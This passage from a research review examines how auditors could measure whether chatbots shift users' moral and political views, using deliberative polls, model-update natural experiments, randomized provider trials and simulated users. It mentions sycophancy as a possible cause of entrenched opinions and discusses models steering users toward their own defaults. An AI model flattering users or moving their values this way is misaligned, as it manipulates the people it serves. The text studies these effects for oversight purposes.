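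The spread of opinion fell by 0.13 points on an 11-point scale in the polls but rose after the conversations, by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. Since the rise was not significantly larger than in the travel arm, the policy discussions may not have caused it. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the conversations (+0.03). The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible cause but did not test it. The results may also differ because people in a poll discuss the issues with others who disagree, while a chatbot's user talks only with the model.

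#### The case for the yardstick and its limits

The main attraction of deliberation is that people can agree on a fair process without agreeing on the answer. Participants in a poll also learn facts, hear from people who disagree, and change their minds mainly because of reasons they accept. If a model moves people in the same way, Hewitt and colleagues argue, there is an initial case for thinking its influence is benign. They also acknowledge several limits:

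- Experts choose what goes into the briefings, and nobody can make that choice from a neutral standpoint.
- All the data come from the United States, and the ideal of deliberation itself comes from Western liberal democracy.
- Polls go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant information had changed within a few years.
- A model might inform people better than the poll did, in which case it would be wrong to penalize it for producing a different result.

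In a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt add that a different random sample might have moved differently. They note that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. For reasons like these, they don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They treat a missing or negative association as a warning, but they don't treat a perfect association as the goal.

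A positive correlation also doesn't show that two sets of changes agree. Suppose support for three proposals rises by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points in a poll, but changes by −0.4, −0.2 and 0 after conversations with a model. The correlation is perfect, although support among the model's users never rose. An auditor should therefore compare the direction and size of each change as well. If the people who wrote the briefings share a leaning with the models, that leaning will count as good influence under the benchmark.

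Even so, the comparison can change which model looks suspect. In the earlier example, model A lowered agreement with the promise item by 0.3 points relative to people who reflected alone, and model B raised it by 0.1. If people who deliberated in groups also lowered their agreement by 0.3, model A would match them and model B would differ from them by 0.4 points, so model B's effect would need explaining, even though it was smaller.

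#### Policies and moral commitments

Policy questions suit this method better than moral commitments do. Support for a wealth tax depends partly on how much money it would raise, which experts can estimate and explain in a briefing. When people change their minds after learning such facts, there is good reason to trust the change. But people can know all the facts and still disagree about whether a promise binds someone. Many moral commitments also concern the user's own life. Citizens who share a tax system have a claim to decide on it together, but it is less clear why the average view of strangers should be the standard for what a man owes his mother.

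An auditor could still run group discussions of the items in the bank, with balanced briefings, as another comparison arm. The result would show whether a model's influence is unusual, but it would be weaker evidence about whether that influence is good.

### Whether any baseline is neutral

Some researchers doubt that any comparison could provide a neutral baseline. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that a moderate view is itself a political position, and that declining to take a side favors whichever side is stronger. Models also learn from biased data and biased human ratings. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished between neutral procedures, aims and effects, and thought neutral effects were impossible. This objection applies directly to directional drift, which measures effects.

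But Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should stop trying. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree and propose eight ways to approximate it. Three of them would lead an auditor to different verdicts:

- Uniform neutrality means giving similar responses whoever is asking. A facilitator that put the same questions to everyone could pass, even if those questions moved most users toward breaking promises.
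- Reflective neutrality means mirroring each user's own leaning. A sycophantic model could pass this test and show no drift, while making everyone more certain of what they already thought.
- Neutrality through diversity means having many models with different leanings. Models A and B could both drift toward their own defaults and pass together, provided that users knew the leanings and had a real choice. A market in which all the popular models leaned the same way would fail.

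The auditor should therefore state the standard before seeing the results and report how far the model departs from it, instead of calling the model biased or neutral. An auditor can show without a neutral baseline that models A and B moved their users 0.4 points apart, but needs one to decide which model is at fault.

Checking a model's answers for balance is not enough either, because a model can give balanced answers and still move opinion in one direction. Fisher and colleagues found that GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion. Frantzi and colleagues found that the same model moved opinion in one direction even when it had not been assigned a stance.

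Stray proposes a standard called "maximum equal approval", which doesn't depend on an answer's effects or on philosophical neutrality. People on each side say whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the best answer is the one with the highest approval rate that is equal across all sides. Suppose 80% of users who began by taking promises strictly say model A represented their side fairly, but only 50% of the others do. A version that 65% of each group approved of would be better. An answer can meet this standard and still be very persuasive, so a model could pass and still cause drift. Users may also not know enough to notice an omission, and on heated topics people tend to see even careful coverage as biased. The standard works best alongside the test with a second facilitator.

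### Revisions that users endorse

A different objection is that the auditor should not judge a revision that the user endorses on reflection. The man with the promise can explain his new view and is glad to have thought it through. According to this objection, his endorsement is enough to justify the change, and calling it bias because many others made the same change disrespects his judgment. Kroner Dale and colleagues raise the related concern that rewarding models for keeping views fixed could stop people from changing their minds when they want to.

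The conversation may also have shaped the man's endorsement. If model B would have left him equally pleased with the opposite conclusion, his approval cannot show that either conclusion was better. People are also poor judges of what influenced them. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* describes an earlier experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which 80% of participants said ChatGPT's statements had not affected their answers, although on the whole the statements had. In the third Kent study, people who received good reasons reported more rethinking than those who received none, but their answers did not move significantly further.

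Endorsement deserves more weight if it survives new information. After the final measurement, the auditor can tell users which way the model leans and how its other users' views shifted, present the case for the other side, and ask whether they stand by their revision. Someone who holds the endorsement view should accept revisions that pass this test and object to those that users take back. If nearly all the revisions survived, the auditor would still report the drift but would not call it a fault.

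This standard is most convincing for commitments that mainly affect the user. When many people revise their views on abortion or on what citizens owe the poor, the result also affects people who never used the model or endorsed the changes. An auditor could accept each revision as reasonable and still object that one company's model had shifted the balance of opinion.

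## Auditing services already in use, from logs and simulated users

An auditor may have to judge a chatbot that millions of people already use, without being able to recruit users and assign them to facilitators. The auditor may still be able to tell from saved conversations whether users' views shifted when the provider changed the model. The auditor can also simulate users with language models or, if the provider agrees, have it randomly assign consenting users to different models. Only random assignment keeps the main strength of a trial, which is that the groups differ only by chance at the start.

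### Model updates as natural experiments

When a provider replaces one version of a model with another, everyone who stays gets a new facilitator on a date they did not choose. Suppose the old version rates the promise item 4.9 and the new one rates it 2.4. If the new version draws users toward its default position, their agreement should start to fall after the switch. The audit has four steps:

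1. Before the old version disappears, put the item bank to both versions. Keep the items on which their defaults differ, and a few on which they agree.
2. Find conversations about those items and score the position in each user's first message, which comes before anything the model writes in that conversation. Hide the dates from the raters.
3. Follow the same users across the switch and test whether their positions jump or begin to bend toward the new default.
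4. Repeat the test on dates when nothing changed, and on the items where the versions agree.

The method assumes nothing else that affects what users write changed at the same time. If shifts as large as the real one appear in the last step, that assumption has failed.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, used version changes in a similar way, but measured the diversity of users' ideas instead of their positions. They suspected a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. In their mathematical model, one AI and 100 people estimate an unknown quantity. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. People mistake their own opinions, repeated by the AI, for independent evidence, so the group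 never settles on the truth if 100 × λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than 1, as it is when both weights are just above 0.1.

To look for the loop in real use, they took 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who shared them in return for free access to GPT models. They used a model to extract over 5 million concepts, then grouped these into a hierarchy from broad themes to specific ideas. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

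The diversity measure is based on the size of the smallest branch of the concept tree that contains two randomly picked concepts. If the tree has a million concepts and that branch always holds 1,000 of them, diversity is log 1,000 / log 1,000,000, or 0.5. Scores range from 0 for identical concepts to 1 for unrelated ones. The researchers then applied a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, and tests whether the slope changes abruptly at that date.

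On the main measure, diversity turned downward at all three version changes they could test (p < .05). The other results were mixed:

- Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.
- At the later of the two GPT-3.5 updates, only two of six diversity measures showed a significant downturn.
- An analysis of the most active 1% of users, which allowed for differences between individuals, linked updates to lower diversity on all six measures. Only two of these results were significant, and the main measure was not one of them (p = .07).

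Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as "partially supporting the hypothesis" and say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. Even a clear result would have shown homogenisation, not directional drift.

#### What else changes with an update

The kink design works if other influences change smoothly. But an update can bring in new users and new uses just as the new model's influence begins. Suppose regular users' agreement with the promise item averages 4.8 before and after an update. If newcomers who average 4.0 write a quarter of the later messages, the overall average drops to 4.6 even though nobody has changed their mind.

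A service's logs can show drift across its users because newcomers differ from earlier users, even if individuals change little. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, traced about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months and found that the user population changed about three times as much as individual users did, mostly because newcomers behaved differently. Following individuals solves this problem, but public logs make it hard. WildChat identifies people only by a hashed IP address, and the larger version that Hicke and Tomlinson analyzed had about 1.4 conversations per address. They also found that it over-represents heavy, skilled users, so Qiu and colleagues' description of the data as free of self-selection is hard to accept.

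Topics also change. In WildChat, requests to generate text grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of conversations in about a year and a half. An auditor who compared all moral language before and after an update could therefore be comparing personal dilemmas with short stories.

The same people may write differently to a new model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that WildChat users settled into habitual wording within three to five conversations. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became about as varied as a new user's. These people chose to try GPT-4, so an unannounced update might have less effect. Still, a scoring method that is sensitive to phrasing could wrongly count this experimentation as a change of view.

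Messages to a chatbot are also an unreliable measure of what the user believes. Someone who asks for an essay against euthanasia may be a student who was assigned that side. Qiu and colleagues' instructions to their extraction model include an example in which a user asks whether any government has studied "reality shifting", the supposed ability to move one's mind into another reality. An auditor can't tell from the extracted concepts whether the user believes in it. To estimate the size of this problem, an auditor can ask a few hundred consenting users to rate the same items in a survey, then check how well the scores from their messages match their ratings.

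#### Changes without a release date

The official date of an update may not be when the model's behavior changed. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same policy questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days. Three changes in the services shifted the answers with little or no trace in the interface. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the existing Opus 5 became much more neutral. At its highest effort setting, it rated 14.3% of presidential actions as having no material long-run effect, compared with 2.5% on the other days before the release. It returned to normal on the day the new model came out.

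An auditor who compared that week with the following one would have found a change in a model that had supposedly stayed the same. Auditors can catch such changes with little effort by running part of the item bank on the service every day through the interface users see. An unannounced change may make a better natural experiment than a public release, because users who don't know about it have no reason to try new topics or phrasing.

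### Random assignment by the provider

A provider can avoid most of these problems by randomizing. It invites users to join a study of how conversations affect opinions, records their commitments, and randomly assigns each account to model A or model B for several weeks. A short weekly survey repeats the main items. The provider compares everyone by assigned model, including those who hardly used it, and corrects for repeated testing if it analyzes the results every week.

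Two studies show what this involves. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run with OpenAI in which people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which people talked to a model about their relationships. The model had either no information about them, a memory of their earlier sessions, or a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire. Both trials recruited people through online research panels, so neither shows how many ordinary customers would agree to take part.

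| | Shi and colleagues | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation requested | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | 15–20 minutes a day for 5 days |
| Varied at random | Topic, and text or voice | Use of personal information |
| Surveys | Before, weekly and at the end | Before, after every session and at the end |
| People at the start | 1,911 completed the first survey | 1,107 completed the first session |
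| People in the analysis | 981 (51%) | 992 (90%) |

Low retention can make an audit much more expensive because it has to recruit more users. An audit that needs 886 users per arm would have to recruit about 990 per arm at the five-day study's retention rate and about 1,730 at the four-week study's rate. Payment probably improved retention in the shorter study, which offered $20 an hour and a bonus for finishing.

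Losing participants can also undo the randomization. Shi and colleagues excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks and 535 for missing the first or last survey. Of those who remained, 31.6% of the group assigned to personal topics had initially chosen AI as a partner for talking about personal issues, compared with 20.2% of the group assigned to non-personal topics. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the exclusions may have left different kinds of people in each. The researchers adjusted for these initial answers, but that can't correct for differences in how people would have changed. An auditor should therefore send the final survey to everyone, however few conversations they had.

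Minutes of use are a poor measure of dose. Over the four weeks, the share choosing AI for personal issues rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and 9.5 in the group free to discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. The effect was also not proportional to the share of relevant conversations, since emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations in the personal group and 9.6% in the free-choice group. In a moral audit, users who never raise a moral question would dilute any effect. The provider could invite everyone to discuss one item a week and give some users unrelated topics as a control group.

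Repeated measurement can show whether a difference lasts. After the first session of a Google DeepMind study, people with either personalized model were less inclined to follow its advice than people with the plain model. Over the next four sessions, this gap narrowed somewhat for the group whose model had the questionnaire summary. Perceived closeness to the chatbot rose at about the same rate in all three groups. Because everyone talked to a chatbot and answered the same questions daily, the design can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of repeated questioning.

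Neither study measured users' moral commitments. The closest measure was a set of questions in the Google DeepMind study about what is acceptable to do with chatbots. After five days, participants were on average 0.74 points more accepting of people sharing intimate information with AI. This result is about the use of AI and doesn't show whether participants' views on promises or loyalty changed. Rahman and colleagues measured value priorities, but only within one sitting. An audit would need to use moral items like theirs over periods as long as those in the two trials.

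This method carries the usual risk of uneven dropout. Its estimate may also be accurate for volunteers but not for users in general, because people who agree to a study of their opinions may be unusually confident in them. The provider can compare volunteers with other users on account age, frequency of use and topics, but not on commitments it has never measured.

### Simulated users as a screen

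A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person with a particular commitment. The auditor has many such users rate the items, talk with each facilitator and rate the items again. This test costs little enough to repeat for every new version. However, it depends on simulated users responding to a facilitator roughly as people do, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 to .99. When the researchers changed a few words in each scenario to alter its meaning, the correlations dropped to between .46 and .64. On a scale from −4 to 4, people rated campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6 and campaigning to free *rightfully* convicted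 ones at −1.35. GPT-4o-mini rated the same two actions at 3.86 and 3.81.

About 190 people rated each version, so noise in the human averages cannot explain the drop. Some of the new scenarios were odd, such as offering to paint a neighbor's dog, and the models are now old. The weakness still matters for moral reflection, because a facilitator often changes one detail of a case and asks whether the judgment still holds. A simulated user that responds to the familiar wording would answer as if the detail had not changed.

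Newer models can also agree with people's verdicts while attributing different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, gave five models the case of a doctor who either reports fraudulent billing or stays silent. Most ranked the doctor's moral character across the choices much as people did. But all five rated the doctor as more motivated to help others when the doctor reported the fraud than when the doctor stayed silent, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, while people's ratings of that motive did not change. Telling the models to answer as people of different ages or backgrounds made little difference, so a thousand simulated users may give only as much variety as a few users.

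Simulated users also behave differently from real users in conversation. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs, and had models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of replies to a challenge and 8.2% of replies to an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back in 27.1% of replies in each case. It disputed the assistant far more often when the assistant's position was judged incorrect, while correctness affected real users' pushback much less. Another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted to challenges much like real users, so an auditor should test each simulator before relying on it.

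Studies of customer service found that simulated users are too easy to deal with. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained polite phrases such as "thank you", about twice the share in real users' messages. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) found that simulators could not reproduce how real people lose interest as they become less willing to buy. A real person who feels pushed by a facilitator might likewise close the window, while a simulated user would continue and perhaps be persuaded.

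#### When the user and the facilitator share a leaning

The greater danger in an audit of drift is that the simulated user has the same leaning as the facilitator. A model told to play a user who believes promises are always binding may return to its own default position during the conversation, whatever the facilitator does. The invented figures below show the average change in agreement with the promise item.

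| | Users simulated by model A | Users simulated by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A as facilitator | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Model B as facilitator | −0.7 | 0.0 |

If the auditor had tested each model only on users simulated by that same model, the results would have been −0.9 and 0.0, and the facilitators would have appeared to differ by 0.9 points. Each column shows that the facilitator accounts for only 0.2 of this, and the other 0.7 comes from the model playing the user. The auditor should therefore test every facilitator on users simulated by several models, preferably from different developers. Some simulated users should also rate the items twice with an unrelated conversation in between, to show how far their ratings slide back without a facilitator.

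Using different models for the facilitator and the simulated users does not help if the models share a leaning. They may then favor the same considerations, and the simulated users would raise none of the objections that people would raise to a one-sided facilitator. Qiu and colleagues also simulated a group of 100 people consulting an authority, with GPT-4.1 Nano playing every role. The group converged on an extreme view on all four topics. This shows that their loop can produce convergence among copies of one model, but it is weak evidence about people, who don't share one set of defaults and were not instructed how far to trust the authority.

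An auditor can check a simulator by repeating a published experiment with it. Lyu and colleagues built rule-based and utilitarian chatbots that moved real people far apart. If simulated users do not move apart when they talk with the same chatbots, the simulator is not sensitive enough to use. Passing this test is only modestly reassuring, since the model's training data may have included the published result.

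Because of these weaknesses, auditors should use the screen only to decide which models to study first. If the screen finds drift, the auditor runs a human study. A model that passes may still cause drift, so the auditor should also run human studies on a random sample of the models that pass. This is the only way to learn how often the screen misses drift.

### Access and consent

Anyone who can use a chatbot can measure its default positions and test it on simulated users, but measuring its influence on real users is much harder. Only the provider knows which version each account received and when, and only the provider can randomly assign versions within its service. Qiu and colleagues therefore consider AI companies well placed to produce better causal evidence. They also suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that volunteers install and that randomly alters the chatbot's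 replies. For example, it could add or remove considerations on one side of a question, though this would test the altered replies more than the model itself.

A provider that audits itself has an interest in finding no drift, and outsiders may be unable to check the result. Hicke and Tomlinson could not release the Copilot conversations, so they repeated their analysis on WildChat and published the code for that version instead. An independent assessor inside the company could check results that outsiders can't. The assessor would need the records of version changes, permission to randomize and survey users, and the right to publish a result the company dislikes, as well as access to the model.

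Logs of moral reflection are unusually sensitive. They can reveal a user's religion, politics or family troubles, and they describe people who never consented, such as the mother in the care-home case. In the Copilot study, software removed personal details before the analysis, the data stayed on secure systems, and the researchers reported only averages over more than 200 users. Such a minimum would also prevent an auditor from reporting on rare dilemmas, where a few details could identify someone.

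Agreeing to share conversations, as WildChat's users did, is not clearly the same as agreeing to have one's moral views scored and tracked. Random assignment needs more explicit consent, because the provider would be exposing people to a model it suspects of shifting their values. But telling them beforehand which shift it expects could change their answers. A reasonable compromise is to tell them at the start that the study concerns changes in opinion and that models will differ, and to explain the rest afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues similarly told all participants at the end, including those who had dropped out, which version they had used and why, and let them have their data deleted. In a moral audit, the explanation should also include which way the model leans, so that users can reconsider any view they revised.
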